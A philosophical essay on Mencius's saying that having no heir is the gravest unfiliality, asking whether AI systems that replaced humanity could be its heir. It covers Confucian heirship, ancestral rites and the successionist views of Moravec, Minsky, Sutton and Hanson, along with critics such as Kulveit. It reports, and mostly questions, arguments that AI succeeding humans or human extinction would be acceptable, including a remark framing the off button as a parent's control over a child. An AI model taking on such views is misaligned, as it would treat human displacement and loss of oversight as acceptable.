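# Mencius on Having No Heir, and Whether AI Could Continue Humanity's Line

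## What Mencius said and why an heir mattered

Mencius 4A26 is a short passage in one of the founding books of Confucianism. Eno (2016), in *Mencius*, translates its opening as "There are three forms of unfiliality, and bearing no heirs is the worst." The passage raises the question of whether AI systems that took humanity's place could count as its heir, or whether humanity would have died without one. Few published works use Mencius to address that question, so most of an answer has to come from what Confucians thought about human heirs.

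The rest of 4A26 gives an example. Shun, a legendary sage king, married without telling his parents because he was afraid of leaving no heir, and a *junzi*, a cultivated Confucian gentleman, considers this as good as telling them. Mencius does not name the other two failings or explain why heirlessness is worse. The last character of his verdict in Chinese, *wu hou wei da*, means "great" rather than "worst", which has some bearing on what he meant.

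### Parents, ancestors and heirs

Mencius (Meng Ke) lived from about 380 to 300 BCE, when the states that had grown out of the old Zhou kingdom were fighting each other with mass conscript armies. On Eno's account, he taught quietly for some sixty years. He then toured the courts in search of a ruler who would govern on Confucian principles, became an adviser to the king of Qi, and resigned in despair after Qi invaded its neighbour Yan. His disciples, or their disciples, probably compiled the *Mencius*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The book reached its full influence more than a thousand years later. It was a central text of the Neo-Confucian movement, which dominated Chinese intellectual life from the thirteenth century to the nineteenth, and this gave a passing remark about heirs nearly the authority of scripture.

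Filial piety (*xiao*) is the respect, care and service that a child owes to parents and ancestors, living and dead. Sano 佐野 (2002), in *儒家系文献における「孝」と「不服従」との関係*, treats supporting one's parents as its most basic form, and cites Confucius's complaint that people of his day meant nothing more by it. Confucius said that people also feed their dogs and horses, so supporting parents without reverence is no different. Mencius makes a similar distinction in 4A19. Zengzi, a disciple of Confucius famous for filial piety, always served his father wine and meat, asked him who should have the leftovers, and said there was more if his father inquired. Zengzi's son served him the same dishes but never asked who should have the leftovers, and claimed there were none so that he could serve them again at the next meal. Mencius says that the son fed his father's mouth and body, whereas Zengzi had nourished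 his father's will.

The duty continued after death. Families made regular offerings of food and respect to their dead, called ancestral sacrifices, which people believed the dead needed. Kotera 小寺 (2015), in *『左傳』における「後」について*, reports the legal historian Niida Noboru's explanation that a dead ancestor lived on the offerings of male descendants and went hungry without them. A household with no male descendant or widow left was called an "extinct household". The sacrifices passed down an ancestral line, a chain of fathers and sons or of those who took a son's place. An heir (*hou*, literally "after") is the person or people who continue such a line and keep up its sacrifices. Birth alone did not make someone an heir, because other people had to recognise the status. Families and rulers could appoint an heir when none was available, and under later law a man without a son could take an appointed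 heir from among his relatives.

### Zhao Qi's list

Mencius does not name the other two failings, so readers have turned to Zhao Qi (108–201 CE), who wrote the earliest surviving commentary on the book. Zhao Qi says the three come from ritual. A son is unfilial if he flatters his parents and goes along with them until they fall into wrongdoing, if he will not take office for the salary when his family is poor and his parents are old, or if he does not marry, has no son, and so ends the sacrifices to his forefathers. Kotera quotes the third alongside 4A26 at the start of the article, as evidence of how seriously people in premodern China took continuing the male line.

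According to Zhao Qi, having no heir is the gravest failing because nobody will be left to offer food to the ancestors once the present generation has died. He does not mention the happiness of having children, company in old age, or the wishes of grandparents. Elsewhere, Mencius even lists selfish attachment to one's wife and children as unfilial if one's parents go without as a result.

Zhao Qi does not explain why having no heir is worse than the other two, but the list suggests a reason. A son who has flattered his father can still start to remonstrate with him, and one who has refused a post can take the next. Both have wronged their parents, who are alive to see them make amends. A man who dies without an heir has wronged his parents and every ancestor before them, and has left nobody who could put it right.

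It is unclear how much of the list goes back to Mencius. Eno warns that Zhao Qi wrote some four centuries after Mencius and that no outside evidence confirms many of his assertions. Zhao Qi also edited and shortened the book he was commenting on. Goldin, in *Mencius in the Han Dynasty*, observes that this version displaced all earlier ones, so scholars can only guess at what those looked like. The items on flattery and on office could easily reflect the concerns of a later age. The item on marriage is better supported, because the example in 4A26, whoever edited it, is about a man who married for fear of having no heir.

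### Why Shun did not tell his parents

Shun's marriage looks like a poor example of filial piety, because he married without telling his parents. Mencius's disciple Wan Zhang raises this problem in 5A2 (Chinese Text Project, *万章上*). He quotes a line from the *Book of Poetry* saying that a man who takes a wife must inform his parents, and adds that if the rule holds, nobody should have kept it better than Shun. The rule was more than a formality. In 3B3 (also in the Chinese Text Project), Mencius remarks that parents and countrymen despise young people who do not wait for their parents' orders and a go-between, but bore holes to peep at each other and climb over walls to meet.

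Mencius answers that Shun could not have married at all if he had told his parents. This is easy to believe given what the disciple says next about Shun's family. Shun's parents sent him to repair a granary and took away the ladder, and his father set the granary on fire. They also had him dig a well and filled it in, not knowing he had already got out. His brother Xiang then went to Shun's house to claim his lute and his two wives, and found Shun sitting on the couch playing the lute.

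Together, the two passages form an argument that Shun was right to marry without telling his parents. A son owes his parents notice before he marries, and he owes them and their ancestors an heir. Shun could not fulfill both duties, because his parents would have forbidden the marriage if he had told them, and having no heir is the worse failure.

The last step is odd because the gentleman counts Shun's silence as telling his parents. Mencius claims that Shun in some sense kept the rule, though he could have said that Shun broke it for a sufficient reason. He probably thought that a son informs his parents out of regard for them and their family line, and that a son who marries to continue the line shows the same regard. Mencius does not spell this out, but it explains why he describes Shun as blameless rather than merely excusable.

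Another case in Book 4 has the same structure. In 4A17 a court wit named Chunyu Kun asks whether ritual forbids men and women to touch hands, and Mencius agrees that it does. Chunyu Kun then asks about a man whose sister-in-law is drowning. Mencius says only a beast would not reach out to her, and he calls doing so "balancing circumstances", in Eno's translation. In both stories the rule still holds in general, but it gives way when keeping it would destroy something more important, and the person who breaks it does only what the emergency demands. Shun otherwise remained filial despite his parents' malice. In 5A1 Mencius describes him as still longing for their affection at fifty, even though he had the whole kingdom, and in 4A28 he says that Shun served his father so completely that the old man was pleased in the end. Anyone who wants to use Shun's exception to defend a handover from humans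 to AI has to accept these limits too.

Mencius's case for Shun does not rest on heirs alone. In 5A2 he does not mention them. He argues instead that for man and woman to live together is the greatest of human relations, and that telling his parents would have made Shun forfeit it and set him at odds with them. A reader could conclude that marriage mattered to Mencius for its own sake and that the heir in 4A26 was secondary. But the two reasons are compatible, since marriage was the ordinary way to get an heir, and Mencius may have been answering different people.

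Scholars disagree about why the book includes such stories. In Warp, Weft, and Way's *What Is Shun's Awful Family Doing in the Mencius?*, a discussion among specialists in Chinese philosophy, one contributor thinks Mencius used them to show that apparent moral dilemmas have solutions. Another thinks they show even an exemplary person doing wrong when emotion overcomes him. The original poster suspects that Shun was already famous, people told embarrassing tales about him, and pious moralists had to make the best of it. Frog in Well's *bad sons* (2009) reports a related view from the historian Mark Edward Lewis. Lewis thinks the older story came from a world in which a father's authority was not supposed to pass to his son, so father and son had to be opponents. In his view, Mencius was explaining away unfilial conduct in a tale that had never been about filial piety.

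If that is right, 4A26 is partly an excuse made up after the event, which is a reason to give its ranking less weight as philosophy. If anything, the passage is then better evidence of what Mencius's audience took for granted, because they would not have cleared Shun on the ground that he needed an heir unless they already thought that need was overwhelming.

### How firm is the ranking?

Mencius gives another list of unfilial acts in 4B30, and having no heir is not on it. He names five things that people of his time commonly called unfilial (text and translation in Chinese Notes' *離婁下 Li Lou II*). Three are failing to support one's parents because of laziness, because of gambling and drinking, or because of love of money and selfish attachment to one's wife and children. The other two are indulging one's senses until one's parents are disgraced, and brawling until they are in danger.

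He gives the list in defence of a friend. The whole country called Kuang Zhang unfilial, and a disciple wanted to know why Mencius kept company with him. Kuang Zhang had reproached his father over a moral matter, the two had fallen out, and the father would no longer let him come near. He then sent away his own wife and drove out his son, and went without their care for the rest of his life, because he thought it would be a great crime to enjoy a family while he was cut off from his father. Mencius finds him guilty of none of the five. One might have expected a man who held that heirs come before everything to say something about the banished son, and he does not. (The son was alive, so the line had not ended, and that may be all there is to it.)

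The two lists are compatible if they answer different questions. In 4B30 Mencius says he is reporting common usage, and all five items are injuries to living parents. Zhao Qi claims to draw his three from ritual, which extends to the dead. In 4B13 Mencius says that caring for parents in life does not qualify as the "great" matter and that only seeing them off properly in death does. He uses the same character, *da*, when he singles out heirlessness in 4A26. So "great" may mark the failing that affects the dead, rather than the most wicked one. That would fit the evidence better than the idea that Mencius thought a childless man worse than one who lets his father starve.

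Later law supports this. Wakae 若江 (1997), in *『元典章』及び『唐律疏議』に見られる前近代中国の「不孝」罪*, examines the crime of "unfiliality" in the code of the Tang dynasty (618–907), where it was one of the ten gravest offences. It covered insolent acts by a child against a parent or by a junior against a senior. Dying without a son is a misfortune or an omission, hardly an insolent act. Learning 4A26 as boys did not lead officials to treat people without heirs as criminals.

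Zhao Qi's wording leaves open whether a couple who marry and hope for a son but never have one are unfilial. His phrase, "not marrying and having no son", most naturally describes a man who refuses to marry and consequently has no son. On that reading the fault lies in the refusal, and a man who has done what he could is unlucky but not unfilial. Shun's example supports this reading, since Mencius approves of his marrying to get an heir, before anyone could know whether a child would follow. If the fault lies simply in having no son, however, infertile couples are unfilial too, and many families certainly acted as though they were. In either case the dead receive no offerings, and this practical problem, more than any question of blame, made people look for substitutes when they had no son by birth.

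### The dispute over *wu hou*

Some modern readers deny that the saying is about having children. They take *wu hou* to mean "not acting as a descendant should", so that Mencius condemns people who neglect their duties to their elders. This reading has some support, since *hou* can refer to the younger generation in general. The verb *wei* in the sentence about Shun can also mean "is" as well as "because of", so the sentence could mean "Shun married without telling his parents, and this was *wu hou*", a lapse in a descendant's manners. The reading would also explain why 4B30 has no item on heirs, and it would free Confucianism from a doctrine that has caused a lot of misery.

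The passage itself is evidence against this reading. If Shun's silence were an instance of the worst unfilial failing, Mencius could hardly add that a gentleman regards it as equivalent to telling his parents. He would also be accusing Shun of that failing two passages before holding him up as the model of "Great Filiality". And in 5A2 he defends the silence without reservation.

The way other early writers used the phrase is an even stronger objection to reading it as failure in a descendant's duties. Kotera collects passages with *hou* from the *Zuo Tradition*, a long narrative history that says much about the kin groups of the period before Mencius, and defines the word there as the successor or successors in such a group. In one story, a nobleman of Lu named Shuya backs the wrong candidate for the succession. His brother sends him poison and tells him that if he drinks it, he will have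 *hou* in Lu, but if he refuses, he will die and have no *hou* as well. Shuya drinks, and the state establishes his descendants as the Shusun lineage. His brother was threatening to leave him without an heir, and the threat would make no sense if having no *hou* meant failing in a descendant's duties.

Other passages use *hou* in the same way. After the king of Chu had destroyed a great clan, he remembered how well one of its members, Ziwen, had governed. He asked how he could encourage good conduct if Ziwen had no *hou*, and restored Ziwen's grandson to his post. In Jin a minister argued that if the loyal Zhao family were left with no *hou*, people who did good would become afraid, and the ruler gave the surviving boy his family's land back. The word appears alongside the rites in Song, where the duke told a fugitive nobleman that the sacrifices of his clan must not end, and the fugitive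 replied that it would be a kindness to allow the clan *hou*. Mencius himself, in 1A4, repeats Confucius's curse that whoever first made human figures to bury with the dead should have no *hou*, which is a curse on the man's posterity and has nothing to do with his manners.

So *hou* in 4A26 means heirs. The revisionist readers are partly right, though, because in these stories an heir is more than a surviving child. After Qi cut off the feet of a nobleman named Bao Qian as punishment, its people sent for Bao Guo, a kinsman who had left the Bao family to serve another house, and made him the family's *hou* because he had served that house loyally. Qi also made a great-grandson of the admired Jingzhong heir of the Gao family, as part of a bargain with a rebel who would give up his town in return. In each case other people chose the heir, partly because of his own conduct or an ancestor's.

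### Sons, daughters and divorced wives

The most serious moral objection to the saying concerns how people used it. Zhao Qi's gloss has "no son" where Mencius has "no heir". Early ritual texts that Kotera quotes list seven grounds on which a man could divorce his wife, and the second, after disobedience to his parents, is that she had no son. Kotera points out that the word for child in these texts means a male. A woman with several daughters but no son could therefore lose her home for having failed her husband's ancestors. Niida adds that continuing the house also secured the inheritance of its property. A family that wanted a son for the sake of its land, rather than out of piety, could still quote Mencius to justify it.

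The traditional story of Confucius's birth shows this attitude. Shen 沈 (2018) retells it in *一再被误解的孔子*, a popular article defending the Confucius family against the charge that its men kept divorcing their wives. Confucius's father had nine daughters by his principal wife and a son with a lame leg by a concubine. Only a boy could carry on the family rites, hence the folk saying that nine girls are worth less than one lame leg. The father was dissatisfied with a disabled heir, so at about seventy he took a girl not yet twenty, and she bore him Confucius. Much of this may be legend. Shen presents it as background, without suggesting that the father's motive needs defending.

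A Confucian today can reply by separating the duty from the old rule about who could perform it. Nothing in Mencius's word, *hou*, restricts it to males; the restriction came from a kinship system in which daughters left to join their husbands' lines. If that system changes, a daughter can make the offerings and carry the family's memory as well as a son. Modern philosophical restatements of filial piety make this separation easier. Yang 杨 (2015), in *论传统孝道中的生命本体意识*, finds the deeper content of filial piety in an awareness of where one's life comes from and a concern for "the eternity of life", neither of which depends on the sex of the child. On this reading, the cruelty to sonless wives was an abuse that the principle never required.

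The reply is weak as history, because Mencius lived inside that kinship system and gives no sign of wanting it otherwise, and Zhao Qi was surely right that he had sons in mind. It is much better as a proposal for how to hold on to the saying, since the reason behind it, that the dead should receive their due, is no reason to prefer sons once daughters can provide it. But a Confucian who says that what an heir does matters more than the traditional qualifications has dropped one qualification on principle, and must then say which of the others to keep and why, including human birth and membership of the family.

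### What an heir supplies

Any proposed heir, including an AI system, has to meet the needs that made heirs matter. Yang names three ideas within traditional filial piety that correspond closely to those needs: continuing posterity, service to the dead, and "imperishability", the hope that something of a person outlasts the body.

An heir continues the line of descent. In Chinese thought, he carried his ancestors' *qi* because he came from their bodies. *Qi* is the vital stuff that makes up bodies and spirits, and parents pass it to their children. On this view, the ancestors are still partly present in him.

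An heir also continues the rites. This is the need Zhao Qi names, and it is the hardest to meet because the heir must do more than survive. A dead father whose sons never bring offerings goes as hungry as one who had no sons. The heir has to know who the dead are and what he owes them, and he has to be someone whose offerings count.

An heir also continues memory and work. The *Zuo Tradition* tells how Yu Quan of Chu threatened his king with a weapon to make him take good advice, then cut off his own feet as punishment. The people of Chu made him keeper of the gate and had his heirs hold the office after him. The heirs of such a man keep up his task and his reputation, but they cannot improve the reputation they receive. Mencius remarks in 4A2 that a hundred generations of filial sons could not change the shameful posthumous names by which later ages remember tyrants.

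## The claim that AIs are humanity's descendants

Since the 1980s, several prominent AI researchers have called intelligent machines the children of humanity. If they are right, humanity would not obviously lack heirs in a world it had left to AI. None of them was answering Mencius, and most argue from evolution, so applying their claim to his saying is an inference beyond what they wrote.

### Mind children

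The roboticist Hans Moravec made the idea that AIs are humanity's descendants famous in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted that cultural change would sweep away the human race and that its "artificial progeny" would usurp its place. He argued that genes defined our distant ancestors almost completely, but that people now also rely on a growing body of cultural information stored in their nervous systems, libraries and computers. This culture still needs human beings to sustain it, but machines do a little more of the work each year, and Moravec expected them eventually to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would have been outcompeted.

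Moravec also complained that although a person's genes usually survive in offspring and relatives, much of what their mind has worked to acquire dies with them. He hoped mind children would preserve it. This hope resembles the "imperishability" that traditional filial piety sought through heirs, although Moravec came to it from robotics.

In his later essay, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he predicted that robots that reason like humans would appear between 2030 and 2040. He wrote that humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view, and he did not choose between the two. By the middle of the century, he imagined, robot-run companies would pay taxes that funded pensions, and voters would lower the retirement age towards birth until nearly everyone lived on the robots' work. The robots would have no vote,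 and their makers would build them to enjoy serving. A Confucian would see children supporting their aged parents here, but might also remember Confucius's remark that people feed their dogs and horses too, so supporting parents without respecting them is not enough.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took up Moravec's phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, published in *Scientific American* (Minsky, 1994). He concluded that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children." Unlike Moravec, he had in mind people turning themselves into machines by replacing their worn-out organs with artificial ones, then parts of their brains, and eventually the whole brain. He therefore saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". This is a claim about survival, since a person who has become a machine and lives on does not yet need an heir. But Minsky's closing argument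 would also apply to heirs, and its appeal to a debt to the dead is about as close as any of these writers comes to Mencius. He wrote that we owe our minds to the lives and deaths of all the creatures that took part in evolution, and that our job is to see that their work does not end in waste.

### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for helping to develop reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from the rewards its actions bring. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions; they will not stop at the human level; and the most intelligent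 things will gain resources and power over time.

Patel accepted all four, but they establish very little about parentage, because they would work just as well if the superior intelligence had come from another star. They also allow that enhanced humans could succeed us instead.

Sutton has other reasons for welcoming succession. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he sees building one as a triumph of that effort. He also asks his listeners to take the point of view of the universe. Humans, animals and plants are replicators, and parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. AIs are designed, and they will be able to design other AIs. Sutton ranks this change from replication to design with the appearance of stars, planets and life, and thinks we should be proud of it.

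The appeal to design is hard to reconcile with the language of parenthood, because Sutton expects that future AIs may not replicate at all. He seems to notice the problem. He told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to call them our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to say that they are not us and be horrified, and he found it strange that such a strongly held feeling could be a choice. He is more definite elsewhere. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore reports that Sutton asked the *Wall Street Journal* whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Sutton added that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their end would be OK.

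The button is shocking only if the AI already counts as a child. Someone who doubts that will see it as something like the emergency stop on a factory machine. Comparing AIs to children also raises the question of what they would owe their parents. Sutton doesn't discuss this; he asks what parents should allow their artificial children. In Mencius's world, children owed their parents food, reverence, burial and offerings, and Shun kept serving his father even after his father had tried to kill him.

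Patel also argued that kinship doesn't guarantee a good handover, since Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He proposed giving AIs sound values without planning their lives for them, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton wondered whether any values are universal enough for this, and suggested that we should also want any change to be voluntary rather than imposed by some people on others. That demanding condition is hard to reconcile with his first premise, that nobody can speak for humanity, because it is then unclear who could volunteer on humanity's behalf.

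### Hanson's argument

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, thinks we have no choice about whether AIs are our offspring. In his 2023 Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he called future human-level AIs "literally our descendants", and he defended the word "literally" in a later post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*.

Hanson's argument begins with a general account of natural selection. Selection favours things that tend to cause similar things to exist later, when those later things have the same tendency. Such things spread wherever they can. Hanson calls the similar later things "descendants". A thing can get descendants by making new things like itself, which he considers the most important way, or by making its neighbours more like it. It can also get them just by lasting, because its own future version counts as a descendant, as a person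 tomorrow is a descendant of that person today.

Hanson treats DNA as one way that things pass on their features and culture as another, and believes that culture has long been the stronger influence on human evolution. He uses "genes" for whatever parts of a person code for behaviour, including the parts learned from others. AI developers want their systems to live and work among people, so they are giving them human tendencies, which Hanson lists as including laughter, love, friendship, markets, law and democracy. AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass these features on, which makes them our descendants by his definition, since it doesn't mention DNA.

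He says evolved creatures are reliably wary of rivals who exist alongside them, even similar ones, and reliably indulge their descendants, even strange ones. He concludes that people who fear AI have mistaken it for a rival, like an invading alien civilisation, and that fighting one's own descendants for being strange is a "huge evolutionary mistake".

Hanson acknowledges that his definition is wide. If you kick some pebbles and they knock others in the same direction, the moving pebbles are technically your descendants. They are poor ones, since they share few features with you and friction soon stops them, just as a mule's line ends because it is infertile. An avalanche lasts longer, and a nuclear chain reaction longer still, but both die out. A computer virus that copies itself is a better descendant, and one that can alter its copies is better still because its lineage might adapt and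 last. A novel resembles its author in some ways, and if it influences other writers, they and their novels are the author's descendants too.

Almost anyone has countless descendants of this kind, so Hanson needs a way to choose among them. He says the ones most worth indulging inherit more of your features, most need your support, do the least harm to your other descendants, and are likely to reproduce and spread in a wide range of circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these standards, mainly because they are absorbing nearly everything in human culture that they can.

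Hanson's own standard about harm counts against the kind of succession that people fear most. Human children are also our descendants, on any definition, and an AI that wiped them out would have done our other descendants about as much harm as possible. He argues in the *Quillette* article that AIs were then very far from being able or inclined to kill everyone, but he made that forecast in 2023, and calling AIs descendants doesn't support it.

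An analogy in the same article has a similar weakness. Hanson imagines someone who wants to forbid people to leave Earth because settlers in space would one day outnumber those at home and might kill them. He calls this silly because the settlers do not exist yet and would be our descendants as much as anyone. But he allows that once both groups exist, it might make sense to back one's own side. He also allows some hostility now from people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. Applied to AI, this second exception is broad enough to cover every parent who thinks her grandchildren would fare badly in a world run by machines.

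### Objections and Hanson's answers

Some of Hanson's readers complained that biologists do not talk this way. One commented that very few evolutionary biologists would accept such a stretched meaning, since in their field a descendant is an offspring, or an offspring's offspring, and a gene is nearly always DNA. Hanson replies that "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of selection, which covers evolution by DNA as a special case.

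Hanson is free to define "descendant" as he likes, so this complaint does not refute his argument. But it does expose a weak step, because he takes his evidence about indulgence from the narrow sense of the word and applies it to the wide one. The claim that evolved creatures indulge their descendants is easy to believe of birds feeding their chicks or parents paying school fees. It is much harder to believe of everything Hanson's definition covers, which includes pebbles and novelists' imitators. Novelists do not usually treat their imitators as their children.

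*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics (the study of how culture evolves), uses evolutionary theory to dispute the argument. It grants that machines will probably inherit our memes, the pieces of culture that people copy from one another. But a human being carries several lineages, each with its own generations, so the post asks, "Descendants on which lineage?" Machines that took over our culture and displaced our bodies would continue one lineage and end another. The post adds that, by Hanson's reasoning, the gut bacteria a person excretes are also descendants, yet we did not evolve to put them before our children. On this view, people who resist AI are not making an evolutionary mistake, but siding with their genes in a conflict between their genes and their culture.

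Hanson would probably say that they are backing the losing lineage. DNA "was a temporary choice", he writes, and was never going to last forever. That may be a good prediction about which lineage will win, but it gives nobody a reason to want that lineage to win. According to the same blog, culture is already winning at the expense of births, because time and money spent on learning and spreading ideas are not available for babies, and this accounts for most of the fall in fertility in rich countries. Whether or not it explains that much, the trade-off is real. A scholar who put off marriage for his books would have plenty of descendants in Hanson's sense, but Mencius could still have called him unfilial.

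The most damaging objection is that Hanson never shows why anyone should care about having AI descendants. As another reader put it, our instincts and traditional cultures have taught many of us to care about biological descendants, but not about artificial ones, least of all if they replace the biological ones. Calling AIs "descendants" does not make us care about them in the same way.

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that selection will eventually produce beings who place a simple, abstract value on having more descendants, whether biological or artificial. He also told the philosopher Agnes Callard, on their podcast Minds Almost Meeting, that we should expect evolution to shape a creature's idea of the good, as well as its desires, so that it reproduces. Callard responded with the example of a hill where, over time, the rounder objects with less friction have rolled to the bottom.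 One lesson of the example is that a hill can sort objects without giving any of them a reason to roll. Hanson may be right about what beings in the far future will value, but a woman who cares about her grandchildren and has no interest in her influence on the universe is not making an error just because selection may one day favour people unlike her.

A further objection is that people don't value descent as such. They love particular people, and they feel attached to humanity in general because humans share traits such as the capacity for human-like experience. But if love for particular people were what mattered, we would have no reason to care about humans born in ten thousand years either, since nobody alive has a relationship with them. Hanson has long pressed this point. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he took a warning by Muehlhauser and Salamon that AI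 might destroy what humans value, replaced their references to machines with "descendant", and found that the warning still made sense. He argued that it hardly matters whether our descendants are machines or "biological meat", because people dread being succeeded by somebody with more power and different values. Parents have always feared this and tried to pass on their values.

Hanson is right that strangeness alone cannot disqualify AIs as descendants, since it would also disqualify our distant human descendants. A reader who wrote that AIs "might as well be alien invaders" also overstated the case, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and no alien would have. But the point about shared experience still holds. People in ten thousand years will presumably still know what grief is like, while it is an open question whether an AI system could. Under Hanson's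 definition, the system would be a descendant either way.

### Why the idea appeals

Successionism is the view that a handover to AI would be good, or at least acceptable, even if humanity ended. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, a critic of the view, argues that it might spread, whether or not it is true, because it makes a painful prospect bearable.

Kulveit starts from the idea that people find it uncomfortable to hold conflicting beliefs and readily adopt a story that relieves the tension. AI produces a lot of this tension. Many people who build it know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they also want to be the heroes of their own lives. The thought that machines will make human skill and creativity obsolete is sad, and the thought of extinction is dreadful. People also want to be on the winning side of history, and the last few centuries have taught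 them to expect good things from technology. The story that AI will replace us and that this will be wonderful removes all of these discomforts at once. According to Kulveit, people rarely invent such stories from nothing. They recombine old ideas, and he lists "AIs as our children" among these, quoting Moravec and Sutton. In the Moravec quotation, which suits Kulveit's case well, Moravec says he is less alarmed than many others because he considers the machines our progeny.

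The image has spread. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. The story comes from one guest's paraphrase, but the host clearly meant this as good news. He was talking about uploading human minds, which is closer to Minsky's idea than to Hanson's.

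A commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that he should answer his opponents' arguments before psychologising them, and that somebody could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. The objection is fair, and Kulveit conceded that he could have used several examples instead of one. A comforting belief can be true. The Confucian doctrine of heirs was also comforting, at least to men with sons, who could expect somebody to feed them after death. Kulveit's account does justify some suspicion when AIs are called "children" by people who would otherwise have to think of themselves as endangering other people's children.

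One of the direct arguments in Kulveit's appendix is that countless generations struggled and made sacrifices to get us here, and going extinct would betray them all. Minsky had appealed to the same obligation but concluded that we should go on to create machine successors. Minsky thinks we honor our ancestors enough if minds continue and improve, while Kulveit thinks that most people want their own children to inherit the future and that our ancestors would have wanted this too. Showing that AIs are descendants in Hanson's sense would not settle this disagreement.

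### Cause, likeness and heirship

Much of the confusion comes from using "descendant" for three different relations: being caused by something, resembling it, and being its recognised heir.

Even for Hanson, a descendant must be both caused by its ancestor and similar to it. Smoke from a factory is not the factory's descendant, because it is nothing like a factory. A distant species that had courts, music and jokes would resemble humanity in ways that matter to us, but it would not be our descendant if humanity had no part in producing it. AI systems plausibly meet Hanson's definition already, since people build them and they reproduce a good deal of human speech and behaviour.

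How closely an AI must resemble humans to count as their descendant depends on what one wants to preserve. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) is a blog post whose author sees a significant chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. The post suggests that such an AI might still be our "worthy descendants", because it might be humanity, or at least much of what is worth preserving in humanity. Only an admirable superintelligence would be worthy in this sense, though humans would have caused a cruel or empty one just as surely.

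Mencius's saying is about having an heir, and neither causing someone to exist nor resembling them is enough to make them one's heir. Any children of Shuya's would have been just as much his, and just as like him, if he had refused his brother's poison. By drinking it, he secured them a recognised place in Lu. (His brother may have meant to kill them as well, but the story is about their standing in the state.) Bao Guo became the Bao family's heir without being Bao Qian's son. He was a kinsman, so descent still helped to decide who could be a candidate, though it did not decide who became the heir.

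Hanson could therefore be right about everything he says of selection, and humanity could still die without an heir. He asks which later beings we should indulge, while Mencius asks what we owe to those who came before us. An heir is the person through whom we continue to meet that obligation. A machine civilisation might carry human law, music and mathematics across the galaxy and have no more regard for the human dead than we have for the fish we came from. It would be an excellent descendant by Hanson's standards, but it would not have reassured Zhao Qi, who feared that nobody would be left to make the offerings.

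Sutton's remark that we can choose whether to call AIs our offspring is closer to the Confucian view than Hanson's theory is, because people did choose heirs. But they did so through acts that others acknowledged, and the heir took on duties in return. A private decision to feel proud of the machines involves no acknowledgement by others and gives the machines no duties. Also, when a Chinese nobleman died without an heir, his surviving kin or ruler could still find one for him. Humanity has no kin or ruler to do this, so if the last people died before recognising an heir, only the AIs would be left to say that they were one.

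## Continuing a line by birth

Most Chinese families never had to look for an heir, because they had a son who grew up and made the offerings when his father died. The strictest Confucian account of heirs is modeled on this ordinary case. It holds that a dead man can receive offerings only from someone whose body comes from his own, or at least from a forefather they share.

### The body that parents leave behind

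In the opening chapter of the *Classic of Filial Piety*, Confucius tells Zengzi that people receive their body, hair and skin from their parents, and that filial piety begins with not daring to injure what they were given. Zengzi puts it more strongly in the *Record of Rites*, an early collection of texts on ritual, where he describes a person's body as the body his parents left behind. A son who takes foolish risks is therefore careless with something that partly belongs to his parents.

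Later Confucians explained this inheritance by the *qi*, both bodily and mental, that parents pass to their children. Ip 葉 (2014), in *儒家家庭價值的應用與生物科技倫理*, quotes two seventeenth-century scholars on the subject. Huang Zongxi wrote that father and son are one *qi*, and that a son takes a portion of his father's body to make his own. Wang Fuzhi called descendants the handing on of the body. Ahn (2023), in *The Psychology of a Sacrifice*, translates a passage in which the Korean Confucian Yulgok (1536–1584) concludes that a person's body is not a private thing, because children's breath and pulse are in communication with those of their parents.

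People ought to return what they have been lent. Huang thought that parents hand over moral principle along with the body. He compared the son who guards it to a soldier defending a lone city, and said the son can return it to his parents only when he dies. Wang added that a man without descendants cannot claim to have returned everything whole. Zhao Qi was concerned that the dead would go unfed, but Wang's objection is that a childless man has let something end that was never entirely his.

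Ip reports that Confucians accepted that a child has *qi* from both parents, but thought the father's share decided which line the child belonged to. Wang and another scholar of the time, Gu Yanwu, even held that a man should not go into mourning for a half-brother by the same mother but a different father.

### Why the dead refuse strangers

The rule that spirits accept offerings only from their own kind comes from a ghost story in the *Zuo Tradition*, under the tenth year of Duke Xi (650 BCE). The ghost of Shensheng, a wronged crown prince of Jin, meets a man who once drove his chariot. Angry with Jin's new ruler, the ghost says he has arranged for the neighbouring state of Qin to take Jin, and that Qin will then sacrifice to him. The driver objects that spirits do not accept offerings from people not of their kind, and that people do not sacrifice to those outside their clan. He asks whether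 the prince's sacrifices would not then end. The ghost agrees to ask for something else.

In *Analects* 2.24, Confucius says that sacrificing to a spirit that is not one's own is flattery. He evidently has in mind people who sacrifice to powerful spirits in the hope of a favour.

Neither passage explains why a spirit could not accept a stranger's food. Zhu Xi (1130–1200), the most influential of the Neo-Confucians, tried to explain it, which was harder because he did not believe in a soul that survives intact. According to *Zhu Xi's Prayers to the Spirit of Confucius* (Tillman 2004), he held that at death the lighter part of a person's spirit rises, the heavier part sinks with the body, and the *qi* disperses. He thought a violent death could delay this dispersal but not prevent it, and he accepted the old story of Boyou, a murdered nobleman whose ghost took revenge until a statesman gave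 Boyou's son his father's office.

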